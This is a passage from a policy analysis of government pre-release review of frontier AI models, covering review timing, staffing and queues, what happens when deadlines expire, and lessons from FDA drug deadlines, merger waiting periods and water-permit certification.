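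A developer may retrain an AI model until shortly before release, whereas a drug stays the same while officials read the trial results. Early filing therefore works best for things that change less, such as security arrangements, test design and the connection to government computers.

Suppose a review needs eight days for security documents, six to connect the model and 16 to test it. If officials do these jobs one after another once the model is finished, the developer waits 30 days. If they finish the first two during training, the developer waits 16 days, though officials still do 30 days of work. If the last round of reinforcement learning changes the model enough to require eight days of repeat tests, the wait rises to 24 days, still six fewer than if the whole review had begun after training.

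### Evidence that would settle the timing

The best test of whether governments should approve training runs would be how accurately developers can forecast the results. Before each run, a developer could give officials sealed predictions, such as a 90% chance that the model will solve between 40% and 55% of a fixed set of hacking tasks. Officials would then compare the predictions with the results. If about nine in ten results fell inside such ranges, and the ranges were narrow enough to be useful, approval based on forecasts would be more defensible. If models often scored above the range, officials would be approving runs without knowing how capable the models would be.

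For accidents, investigators need to know whether anyone could have found the fault before the run or test began. An independent team could go through the roughly 30 disclosed incidents and separate faults visible in a plan, such as unrestricted internet access, from faults that only an inspection of the machines would reveal. A compulsory risk assessment could prevent many accidents if most of the faults were visible in the plans; if not, governments should spend on inspectors and embedded evaluators instead. Developers should not do the sorting, because a company has an interest in calling its own mistake unforeseeable.

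The effect on waiting time is easier to test. CAISI could randomly assign volunteer developers to early or ordinary filing, then record the wait after each model was finished and the total hours that officials and developers spent on the review. With so few frontier models each year, the comparison would take time to become reliable, so CAISI should include major updates as well as new models. It should also record how often late training forced officials to repeat their work, since frequent repeats could cancel out the time saved by early filing.

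## How long a sound review takes and what deadlines do to it

Thirty days is enough time to answer only some questions about a model. Reviewers can measure how often it solves a fixed set of hacking tasks in a few days. Learning whether it helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work can take months, because reviewers have to watch people attempt the work with and without it.

### Observed testing times

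A developer waits while reviewers get the model running on their computers, test it and write up the results. Reviewers rarely publish how long each step took. In Britain, one series of 122 test runs took four days in July 2026, and the results came out about a week later. Arranging access and designing the tests would take additional time.

Four days of runs can also leave a lot of doubt about how often a model misbehaves. Even if all 122 runs had been attempts at the same task and the model had misbehaved in none of them, its true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 2.4%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing 122 runs without misbehaving. That rate would be worrying for an agent that customers run a million times a day.

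The Fable dispute is only a rough guide to how long a review takes. The export controls lasted 18 days, which was long enough for Anthropic to train a new filter and for CAISI to test it. Reviewers can therefore recheck a safeguard in under three weeks when a cabinet secretary is waiting for the answer. A first review of an unfamiliar model would probably take longer.

CAISI has the most experience of any American reviewer, but when NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, it didn't say how long they took. The total also appears to include assessments of models already on the market. Tom's Hardware dates CAISI's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to 2024. If CAISI did all the evaluations after those partnerships began, it averaged between 17 and 30 a year. Outsiders don't know whether a typical evaluation took two days or two months.

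### What fits into 14, 30 or 90 days

More computers can shorten some parts of a review. If a model gives dangerous help in one attempt out of 1,000, reviewers need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With enough hardware, they can run those attempts in parallel in an afternoon. But more hardware won't help a biologist read transcripts faster or volunteers learn a laboratory technique sooner.

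The table gives rough estimates based on the kind of work involved. It assumes the model is running on the government's computers on the first day.

| Period | Work that should fit | Work that probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Automated capability tests, or a retest of one changed safeguard | Expert attacks on the safeguards in several fields, then a retest after repairs |
| 30 days | Automated tests, a few weeks of expert attacks, and comments from other agencies as results arrive | Trials with human volunteers |
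| 90 days | A small human trial that officials prepared in advance, or a repeat of the developer's main experiments | Finding harms that appear only when millions of people use the model |

Thirty days is therefore a reasonable limit for the cyber review in Trump's order, if the developer connects the model early. It would be a poor limit for a first judgment on biological weapons, unless reviewers could rely on a recent human trial with a similar model.

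The pace of releases is a reason to keep reviews short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found in 2026 a median of about seven weeks between changes in the leading model. A 14-day review would take up 29% of that interval and a 30-day review 61%. A 90-day review, the length in the draft order that Trump declined to sign, would last nearly two intervals, so a model that ranked first when it was submitted for review might rank third by launch.

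A 90-day wait is less harmful than it sounds if it applies to every developer, because models still arrive in much the same order and customers get as many new ones a year as before. The wait mainly hurts customers, who always use models that are three months older, and developers whose foreign competitors don't have to wait. It does more harm if reviewers can't handle several models at once, because the delay then grows with each new filing.

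### Staff and queues

The number of models under review at any time is, on average, the number that arrive each day multiplied by the days each one takes. With 40 reviews a year of 30 days each:

40 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.3

Suppose one team handles one model at a time. Three teams can supply 1,095 team-days a year, but the reviews need 1,200, so the backlog would grow by three or four models a year. Four teams can supply 1,460 team-days, so they would keep up and be busy 82% of the time.

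With four teams, developers would still have to wait, because filings don't arrive at even intervals. If filings arrive at random and each review takes exactly 30 days, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about two weeks before a team is free. Adding a fifth team would cut that to about three days, even though the five teams would be busy only 66% of the time, which would look wasteful to an auditor.

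Real releases are likely to be more bunched than random ones because developers watch each other. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 17 days after Anthropic released Fable. If six developers file on the same day and all four teams are free, four get answers on day 30 and two on day 60. Those two wait just as long even if the teams were idle the week before, because unused review time can't be saved for later.

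Shared equipment can cause a queue even when there are enough teams. If every review needs eight days on a single classified network, 40 reviews occupy it for 320 days a year. The network would then be busier than the four teams, so hiring a fifth would do little to shorten the queue. Khan pointed out that the number of assessments could grow as developers produce more versions and use more models internally. At 80 reviews a year, even seven teams would be busy 94% of the time.

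CAISI's $10 million a year would barely cover this. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, the money would pay for 33 people, or four teams of eight with almost nothing left for computers. OpenAI's blueprint would also have CAISI's staff write standards, certify private assessors, coordinate with other countries and measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. Khan warned that each of these jobs is scientifically immature and competes for the same few experts.

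Recruiting those experts is hard for political as well as financial reasons. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to run CAISI. According to Tom's Hardware, he was out after four days, and White House officials had been worried about his ties to Anthropic. His departure may discourage other researchers with similar careers, who are the people CAISI most needs.

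### China's filing system

China already puts public AI services through a government process. Under rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, a company whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm within ten working days of offering the service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then has 30 working days (six weeks, or longer if there is a public holiday) from receiving a complete file to register it.

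Since 15 August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI services have also required companies to carry out a security assessment before offering such a service to the public. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the assessment, and the measures set no deadline for that decision.

Under Chinese technical requirements issued in February 2024, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those drawn. It must also show that the model refuses forbidden questions without refusing too many harmless ones. The tests mostly cover what the model says, including whether its answers are politically acceptable. A model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks, so the Chinese process is weak evidence of how long an American-style capability review would take.

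It is better evidence on volume. The regulator registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, about six times the workload in the example above. The regulator can handle that many because each company runs a standard set of questions itself.

Waiting times are hard to establish because the regulator publishes the date it registers a service but not the date of filing. Baidu, a Chinese search company, opened its chatbot Ernie to invited users in March 2023 and to the public on 31 August, 16 days after the measures took effect. Baidu was still improving the product during those five months, so it is unclear how much of the wait the regulator caused.

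### Faster drug reviews after 1992

The longest record of how deadlines affect a technical review comes from US drug approval. In the years before 1992, the FDA took about 31.3 months on average to approve a new drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*. Under that act, drug companies began paying fees that let the agency add roughly 600 staff. In return, the FDA accepted a target of six months for deciding on most priority drugs, those that promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months for most others. After 1997, the 12-month target fell to ten.

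The risk of losing funding pushes the agency to meet these dates. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the FDA to meet them, and that it promises to do so for 90% of new drugs. But the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed too many. It promises a decision by the deadline, not an approval. If it sends an application back with objections on the last day, it has still met its target, and the company may need another year.

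Reviews did become much faster. HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace* (2002) reports that the average review time fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001 for standard drugs, and from 20 months to six for priority drugs. The figures came from the GAO, Congress's auditor. Its report, *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), concluded that the fees had let the FDA hire more reviewers and that this had brought drugs to patients sooner.

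It is less clear how much of this the deadlines achieved. Approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year before the act. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) described a study of 843 drugs submitted between 1977 and 2000, which compared approval times with the size of the FDA's review staff. The researchers concluded that the act itself (abbreviated PDUFA) had no effect. That fits the auditor's finding if approvals sped up mostly because the FDA had more reviewers, regardless of who paid them.

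Reviews got faster, but GAO also found that the act had contributed to a heavier workload and more staff departures at the FDA, and that the agency had a smaller share of its money left for other activities.

### Approvals just before the deadline

A deadline can also change when officials decide. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimated the approval rate in each month of review among drugs not yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month target, the rate in month six was about eight times the rate in month four, and by month eight it had dropped nearly twelvefold. The approval rate had no such peak before the act.

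The standard drugs are even better evidence that the deadline caused the rush. Approvals peaked in month 12 while the target was 12 months, and the peak moved to month 10 when the target was cut to 10 months. A change in the drugs probably would not have shifted the peak by two months in the same year.

There is more dispute about whether the rush hurt patients. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the deadline had more safety problems later. FDA officials challenged the finding that year. The 2012 article used a longer period and several statistical methods, and its main safety analysis covered 337 drugs from after the act. That analysis compared the drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others.

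| Later event | Odds ratio, last two months against other times | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New warning of the most serious kind on the label | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Withdrawal of some dosage forms | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges follow from the article's standard errors. They are wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so the true effect on withdrawals could be modest or enormous. The article sometimes treats these odds ratios as ratios of probabilities, which overstates the effect. If 10% of the other drugs later got a serious warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 27% of the last-minute drugs did, or 2.7 times the rate.

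Difficult drugs may take longer to review, so they could end up near the deadline and cause trouble regardless of it. To account for this, Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, the drug's priority and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition, and compared closely matched drugs. They acknowledged that no method of this kind can rule out hidden differences.

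They suspected that the damage happened in the last stage of review, when officials consult outside experts and settle the label's wording. FDA staff had told the government's inspectors in 2003 that they rushed to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an outside committee, but for the last two months in particular, that pattern was statistically significant in only one of two tests.

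Later studies reached different conclusions. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reported on 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near the deadline had significantly more safety events in the following years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so this result supports the finding on warnings much more than the one on withdrawals.

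By contrast, an FDA study of more than 200 drugs from a similar period found that closeness to the target date predicted neither withdrawals nor serious warnings, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The researchers concluded that reviewers might be unable to spot such problems before approval. But the sample included only 11 withdrawals and 30 new warnings, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The FDA also had an interest in the result.

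*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) appears to weaken the difficult-drugs objection because it studied dates unrelated to any drug's review clock. In the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than double the share of an average month. Approvals also surged at the ends of months and before national holidays. In the United States and Europe, where data on side effects existed, drugs approved during these surges had more reported harms. December's drugs were no more novel than others, and companies had not timed their applications to arrive then.

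Cohen and colleagues think that officials hurry to finish pending reviews. The December surge in approvals was bigger in years when the regulator had approved few drugs earlier, and the drugs approved in those busy Decembers had even more reported harms. They roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure how many patients benefited from getting drugs sooner, so they don't claim that the rush does more harm than good overall.

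The FDA's deadlines clearly bunched its decisions and probably made some of them worse. The size of the harm to decision quality is uncertain, so I would not repeat the figure of 6.92 without its range.

### What carries over to AI

An agency reviewing AI models would face the same incentives to hurry. Everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, but harm from a hasty finding may appear months later or never be traced to it. An agency with four teams and six models to review would be especially tempted to hurry, as regulators seem to have been in busy Decembers.

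A short deadline may harm the review of AI models more than the review of drugs. By the time a company applies to the FDA, it has usually spent five to ten years on human trials, so the reviewers mostly examine existing results. Reviewers of a frontier model produce much of the evidence themselves, so losing a week means they run fewer tests and have less time to interpret the results.

A hurried review is less risky for a hosted model, though, because a developer that keeps the weights can add a filter for every customer within days.

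The FDA's deal also included money for staff, which a 30-day limit alone would not provide. The June draft of the Great American AI Act has about $100 million a year, which comes to $2.5 million for each of 40 reviews. If a month's delay costs a developer $3 billion, as in the earlier liability example, a fee of that size would be less than the developer loses in an hour of delay. Congress would have to let CAISI spend some of the fees on developing better tests, or reviews could crowd out other work, as they did at the FDA.

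To reduce rushed drug approvals, Cohen and colleagues suggested spreading decisions more evenly over the year and sending some drugs from busy periods to a second review before final approval. An AI agency can't easily spread its decisions, because developers choose when to file. A second review is more practical. For a hosted model, another team could repeat part of the testing after launch, without delaying release.

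Reviewers could learn how long a review should take by recording the day they find each serious problem. They should also pick some models at random and have a fresh team test them for another 60 days after the review ends. If the fresh team rarely finds anything serious in cyber tests but often does in biological ones, officials should lengthen the 30-day limit only for biological tests. Counting disasters after release would be slower. At 40 models a year, an agency would need more than eight years to match the 337 drugs in the study by Carpenter and colleagues, and even that sample gave very wide ranges.

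## What should happen when time runs out

Suppose CAISI has 30 days to review a model, and on the last day two of its tests are still running. The law could let the developer release the model anyway, forbid release until CAISI finishes, or give CAISI a few more days. It could also let the developer release it unless officials use another legal power to stop it. Executive Order 14409 has no rule on this, and the August framework was still unpublished in October, according to Conner.

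The choice of default determines who pays when the government is late.

| Default at expiry | Who bears the cost of a late review | What officials must do to hold the model longer |
|---|---|---|
| Release permitted | The public, which gets a model with some tests unfinished | They can't, once time is up |
| Release refused | The developer and its customers, for as long as officials take | Nothing |
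| One limited extension | The developer and its customers for a fixed number of days, then whoever pays under the rule that follows | Give notice, and perhaps a reason |
| Release unless the government invokes a separate power | The public if officials don't act, the developer and its customers if they do | Name a law, meet its standard and defend the decision |

### Automatic release and the overloaded reviewer

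Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could deploy without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". It seems unfair to make a developer wait because of a shortage it didn't cause and can't fix. Automatic release also prevents an official from blocking a product by never finishing its review.

Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, objected that such a system "binds least when capacity is thinnest". If six developers file in the same week and CAISI has four teams, two models may reach the public on day 30 without any government test. A developer that knew CAISI was busy could choose to file that week. The problem could come up often, because CAISI has less than a third of the UK AI Security Institute's staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

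The phrase "other constraints" could also let a developer benefit from its own delay. If the developer hands over the unfiltered version of its model on day 25, CAISI will probably be late, and the developer could argue that it may now release. A statute should not count time lost to the developer's delay toward the deadline.

Khan suggested either giving CAISI enough money to keep up or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension, but did not say how long the extension should be or what should happen when it ends. The American AI Security Act allows one 30-day extension, after which the developer may release the model.

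The extension would help with a short queue, such as six models and four teams, because the last two reviews would finish just as it ended. If nine developers filed at the same time, the ninth review would finish on day 90, and the developer could release its model a month earlier. So an extension would make Khan's problem less common, but only more staff would solve it.

### Refusal by silence

If the law bars release until officials decide, no untested model reaches the public. But officials can block a model without finding a fault, recording a reason or opening the file. They also have little reason to hurry, because the delay harms only the developer and its customers.

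The AI Kill Switch Act applies a limited version of this rule to unanswered petitions against shutdown orders, but those developers can go to court. A refusal with no end date and no appeal would be much worse, particularly for a company that has angered the administration.

Refusing release is easiest to defend when a developer wants to publish a model's weights. An unlimited wait is hard to justify for a hosted model, because officials could go on testing it after launch.

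### De Mooy's proposal

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, proposed a version of the fourth default two days after the White House confirmed that its framework was final. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepted that security review before release is reasonable, but complained that nobody outside government could tell when a review starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when time runs out.

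She would set a maximum period and let the developer release when it ends. Officials who still wanted to restrict the model would have to invoke a defined legal authority and state their basis. Every review would end in one of five ways:

- The developer may proceed.
- It may proceed with conditions.
- It may deploy the model to a limited group.
- It must wait for a bounded period while officials gather more evidence.
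- It faces a restriction under a named legal power.

Officials would give written reasons tied to published standards, and could withhold only what national security strictly required. A developer facing a restriction would learn how to get it lifted, and could appeal to a different government authority. De Mooy also wants annual public figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. If the agency failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. Repeated failures would send the whole scheme back to Congress for renewal.

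She cites export control as a precedent for publishing the rules while keeping the tests secret. For decades the government published the encryption strengths and computer speeds that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods classified.

Two of the outcomes on the list could continue indefinitely. An agency that has fallen behind could order a "bounded" delay on day 30, and De Mooy set no limit on how long the delay could last or how often officials could order one. A limited deployment with no end date could also become a refusal in practice. Congress could fix both problems by allowing only one delay, of a fixed length, and putting an expiry date on every limited deployment.

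#### The power behind the default

Letting developers release on day 30 by default does little to protect them if another law lets officials invoke a broad power within hours and without publishing evidence, as Commerce did against Fable and Mythos.

A very narrow power has the opposite problem. Suppose reviewers find on day 29 that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, and no existing law covers it. The developer could still release the model, and the public would bear the risk. Congress would therefore have to include a backstop in the law that sets the deadline. This could be emergency orders, as in the FRONTIER Act, or a lawsuit, as in Anthropic's draft bill.

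Officials may also avoid using the formal power by making an informal request, as they did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed but warned that this kind of oversight should not become permanent, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government picking the customers. Officials don't have to give written reasons for a request, and the developer has no formal decision to appeal. Refusing may also cost the developer sales, because the federal government is a significant customer, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes. De Mooy's rules would work better if officials also had to log every request to delay a launch.

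### When extra days are worth their cost

An extension is worth its cost when

p × q × H > c × d

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, q is the chance that the extra days avert the harm if it is, and H is the harm in dollars. The daily cost of delay is c, and d is the number of days. The cost should include customers' losses as well as the developer's.

With invented inputs of p = 1%, q = 50%, c = $10 million and d = 14, the delay costs $140 million and has a 0.5% chance of averting the harm, so H must exceed $28 billion for the delay to be worth its cost. The table changes one input at a time.

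| Change from the first case | Harm needed to justify the extension |
|---|---|
| None | $28 billion |
| p rises to 10% | $2.8 billion |
| p falls to 0.1% | $280 billion |
| q falls to 10% | $140 billion |
| c rises to $100 million a day | $280 billion |
| d rises to 30 days, with no change in q | $60 billion |

A bad pandemic would cost far more than any of these figures, while most cyberattacks would cost far less. So the same 14 days could easily be worthwhile for an unfinished biological test and wasteful for an unfinished cyber one.

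The value of p also depends on why the review is late. If the file sat in a queue and nobody tested anything, p is still 1%. If reviewers finished tests that catch 80% of dangerous models and never flag a safe one, and the tests found nothing, p falls to about 0.2%. An extension is then justified only if H exceeds about $139 billion. If reviewers saw a worrying result and want to check it, p might be 10%, and an extension is justified if H exceeds about $2.8 billion. This is a good argument for requiring officials to give a reason for an extension instead of granting one automatically.

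Repeated extensions are harder to justify. If the first 14 days of review have a 50% chance of averting the harm and the next 14 add only 10 percentage points, H must exceed $140 billion for the second period to be worth its cost.

Officials' powers affect q. If reviewers can only advise, and developers ignore half of their warnings, q falls from 50% to 25% and the harm needed to justify an extension doubles to $56 billion. For a hosted model, q is also lower. Testing can continue after launch and the developer can fix or withdraw the model, so an extension prevents only the harm that would occur before then.

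On these figures, the most sensible default for a hosted model is to allow release when the deadline passes, with one short extension if officials can name an unfinished test and explain why it matters. For published weights, an automatic extension would be easier to defend. Better estimates of p and q could overturn both conclusions.

### The merger waiting period

American merger control uses release by default on a large scale. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large enough merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait before completing it.

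The wait before a merger is normally 30 days, as a guide from the FTC (2017) explains, and starts once both agencies have complete filings. If neither agency asks for more information, the companies may complete the deal when the period ends, and the agencies don't send a letter. The agencies can also end the wait early if both agree there are no concerns. Letting the period expire doesn't make the merger lawful, and the government can still sue later.

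An agency that wants more time must send a "second request" for more documents and data before the 30 days are up. The waiting period then ends 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. In an example from the federal rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the agency sends its requests on day 26. One company answers on day 35 and the other on day 44, so the period ends on day 74.

The FTC says companies reported 2,006 deals in fiscal year 2025. The National Law Review put the number of second requests, which begin a full investigation, at 41, or about 2%. Officials therefore let nearly all deals through without one and saved their time for the few that looked harmful. An AI reviewer could do the same if a quick first test could separate worrying models from ordinary ones. But every covered frontier model has already crossed a threshold for dangerous capability, so the share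 needing a longer review would surely be far above 2%.

For the deals that do get a second request, the deadline matters much less. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's study, found that such investigations ending in the first half of 2026 had lasted 9.1 months on average, down from a peak of 13.1 months in the third quarter of 2025. The latest figure covers only 16 publicly disclosed cases, and the firm appears to count from the announcement of the deal, so some of the time passed before anyone filed. Still, these investigations last much longer than two 30-day periods. In 14 of the 16 cases, the federal agencies eventually let the companies close the deal.

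Gathering the documents takes part of that time, and companies often also sign timing agreements, promising not to complete the deal before a certain date. These agreements don't change the legal waiting period. According to *After Responding to the Second Request*, a chapter from a guide for merger lawyers, companies that have answered must still decide whether to start the agency's final clock, and agency staff sometimes dispute that the answer was good enough. A company may reasonably give officials another month rather than provoke a lawsuit. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 looks much like a timing agreement, and other developers would probably make similar deals under any statute that left officials with a strong power in reserve.

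The buyer can also give the agencies more time before they send a second request by withdrawing the filing and refiling within two business days, which starts another 30-day period without a new fee. The FTC allows this once, and only if the deal hasn't materially changed. A similar option would be useful for AI developers. If CAISI needed one more week on day 28 to test a repaired filter, the developer could offer it, so officials wouldn't have to issue an unfavourable or unfinished finding.

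The Justice Department has recently tried to shorten second requests in merger reviews by asking for the most important items first, though it keeps the right to demand the rest. A similar rule for AI would make reviewers list everything they need in a single request. Otherwise they could pause the clock for one document in the second week and for another in the fourth.

### Restarting the clock on water permits

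Some permit laws treat an agency's silence as approval. Section 401 of the Clean Water Act comes close. A dam owner who wants a federal licence must usually ask the state to certify that the dam will meet water-quality standards. If the state doesn't act within a reasonable time, and at most a year after receiving the request, it loses its power to refuse or set conditions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) still decides whether to license the dam, so silence is less risky than it would be under OpenAI's blueprint, where no other agency would have to approve the model.

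States often found a year too short to study a river. They could certify a dam without the information they needed or lose their say over it, so many let applicants withdraw and refile their requests, which gave the states another year.

The best-known case concerned dams on the Klamath River in California and Oregon. Their owner, PacifiCorp, first asked the two states for certificates in 2006. Under a formal 2010 agreement, the states put their reviews on hold, and each year PacifiCorp sent a one-page letter withdrawing and resubmitting the same request. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation is downstream, had not joined the agreement. The dams kept running on temporary licences without meeting modern environmental standards.

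The D.C. Circuit held in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019) that the letters were not new requests and that both states had lost their power over the dams. The court called the arrangement "deliberate and contractual idleness". The arrangement was an extreme case of a common problem. When the parties wrote their briefs, 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC were waiting for a state certificate, and four of them had waited more than ten years.

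The ruling ended only part of the practice. In the D.C. Circuit's *Village of Morrisville, Vermont v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), a village had twice withdrawn and refiled its request to gain time to negotiate better terms. Vermont agreed to the second delay on condition that the village accept the state's recommendations on water flow. The village later challenged the state's conditions in the Vermont courts and lost. It then argued that Vermont had forfeited its power by allowing the refilings. The judges disagreed because the village had refiled for its own benefit.

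States lost when they had arranged the delay themselves. FERC ruled against California after the state explicitly asked an applicant to withdraw and refile over five years. New York asked an applicant to agree to a different date of receipt, which would have moved the deadline. FERC decided that the state had lost its power, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision.

Officials reviewing AI models could use all of these methods. They could ask a developer to withdraw its filing, record a later starting date, or offer more time in return for a concession. Deciding whether a filing is really new would be harder than it was for the Klamath dams, because a developer can retrain a model slightly in an afternoon. Congress could allow the deadline to restart only after a substantial modification, and require officials to publish the original filing date beside the new one.

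#### Refusals to meet a deadline

A state that is short of information can also deny the request "without prejudice", which lets the applicant do more studies and file again. The state meets its deadline this way even if it has no settled objection to the dam. The FDA can do the same with drugs.

Under a strict deadline with no extension, an AI agency with power to refuse release could refuse on day 30 only because it needs another week. The developer might then have to start a new 30-day review, so one short extension would be better for both of them. An agency without that power could similarly recommend that the developer hold the model back until tests are complete.

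The court cases cover only disputes that somebody took to court, so they don't show how often states refuse for lack of time. But waits can clearly be very long despite an official deadline, especially when the applicant doesn't mind waiting. An owner renewing a dam's licence can keep running the dam in the meantime, sometimes under older and easier conditions. A big AI developer can similarly keep selling an earlier model while it waits, but a start-up waiting to launch its first model has nothing to sell.

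Silence can also count as a refusal, as it did for Morrisville at the federal level. FERC did not rule on the village's request to reconsider its decision, so the request was denied "by operation of law", and FERC explained its reasons afterwards. The village then went to court. Even when refusal is the default, a fixed date after which an applicant can appeal is better than an open-ended wait.

### Counting what late reviews miss

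The best evidence for choosing a default would come from the tests that were unfinished when time ran out. Officials could complete those tests after release and record what share revealed a serious danger that the developer could have removed beforehand. That share is an estimate of p × q. If it were one in 20, the 14-day extension in the earlier example would be worthwhile for harms above $2.8 billion. If it were one in 10,000, the harm would have to exceed $1.4 trillion, and automatic release would look much better.

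Late reviews might be too rare for this to work quickly. If there were 40 reviews a year and a tenth were late, officials would have four cases a year to learn from. They could learn faster by also checking what reviewers would have missed in punctual reviews if they had stopped on day 20. The answer would be imperfect, because reviewers plan their work around their deadline.

Officials should also record who caused each delay. If most delays came from developers that delivered models or documents late, pausing the clock for those days would solve the problem, and automatic release would do little harm. If most came from queues inside the government, Khan's objection would be much stronger. If nearly every extension ran to its last day, regardless of which test was unfinished, the agency was probably treating extensions as part of its normal timetable.

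Outsiders would need at least the dates and reasons to check any of this. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

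## How overlapping agencies and disputes between them cause delay

A review can run late even when the reviewers have enough people and computers, because a second agency has a say in the same case. Suppose a model needs 20 days of testing by one agency and 15 by another. If both start on the day of filing, the developer waits 20 days. The table shows four ways the wait could grow.

| Cause | What happens | Days added |
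|---|---|---|
| Dispute over who reviews | Both agencies claim the lead, and neither starts for 8 days | 8 |
| Agencies acting in sequence | The second agency waits for the first one's report before it begins | 15 |
| Duplicate requests | Both ask for the same records in different forms, which costs the developer's staff another 5 days | 5 |
| Reopened result | One agency finds no problem, then another rejects the finding and tests for 15 more days | 15 |

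Reopening a result does more damage than the 15-day delay alone. If a developer knows that another department may overturn a favourable finding, it can't safely promise customers a launch date even after receiving the finding.

### Who decides under the order

Executive Order 14409 made three departments jointly responsible for designing the American scheme and named no chair. It dealt separately with deciding which models the scheme covers.

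| Body | Designing the scheme | Deciding which models are covered |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, for the Defense Department | Joint lead | Decides |
| CISA, for Homeland Security | Joint lead | Consulted |
| Treasury | Joint lead | Not listed |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science and technology assistant | Consulted | Consulted |
| Commerce, through NIST | Consulted | Not listed |

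The process in the right-hand column should prevent a long dispute over coverage, since the NSA's director can decide the question. It also leaves out NIST, and therefore CAISI, which has testing experience. The Federal Register text lets the director consult other Defense Department officials "as appropriate" but has no similar provision for Commerce.

BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the signed order with the draft that Trump rejected in May. The draft told the three leads to consult NIST's director, but the signed order told them to consult Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting through that director. An opinion from CAISI's testers may therefore need approval from Lutnick's office before it counts as the department's view. That could add days, but nobody has shown that it did.

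### CAISI between Commerce and the White House

CAISI was already testing models when Trump signed the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story syndicated in Hindustan Times, reports that some officials were upset because they thought the order assigned CAISI's work to a new group. They blamed Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to play a bigger part in evaluation. Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the agencies carried out the order. A White House spokeswoman replied that numerous agencies were contributing and the entire administration was working closely together.

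CAISI's leadership also kept changing. Chris Fall, who succeeded Collin Burns in April, resigned within months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. According to a White House official cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need for the move. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage CAISI. In November, two former officials said that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

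The move could speed up reviews because the final decision-makers would hear the results sooner. Some people quoted by ABC News thought it might also bring CAISI more money. But staff who formally answer to Commerce and in practice to the White House may need two approvals for one finding. Critics also worry that political officials could soften the testers' reports.

Commerce can also act separately through export controls, as it did against Fable. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) noted that Bessent, who received Amazon's warning, did not directly oversee AI testing. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but those tests had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. CAISI and the export-control office did not act together, even though both are part of Commerce.

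### The October task force

In October, Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period. The period ends on 12 February 2027.

The charter asks for a report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force is also to coordinate agencies including the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the FTC. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* listed three committees and a working group:

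- **Reporting and response**, under Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of research and engineering.
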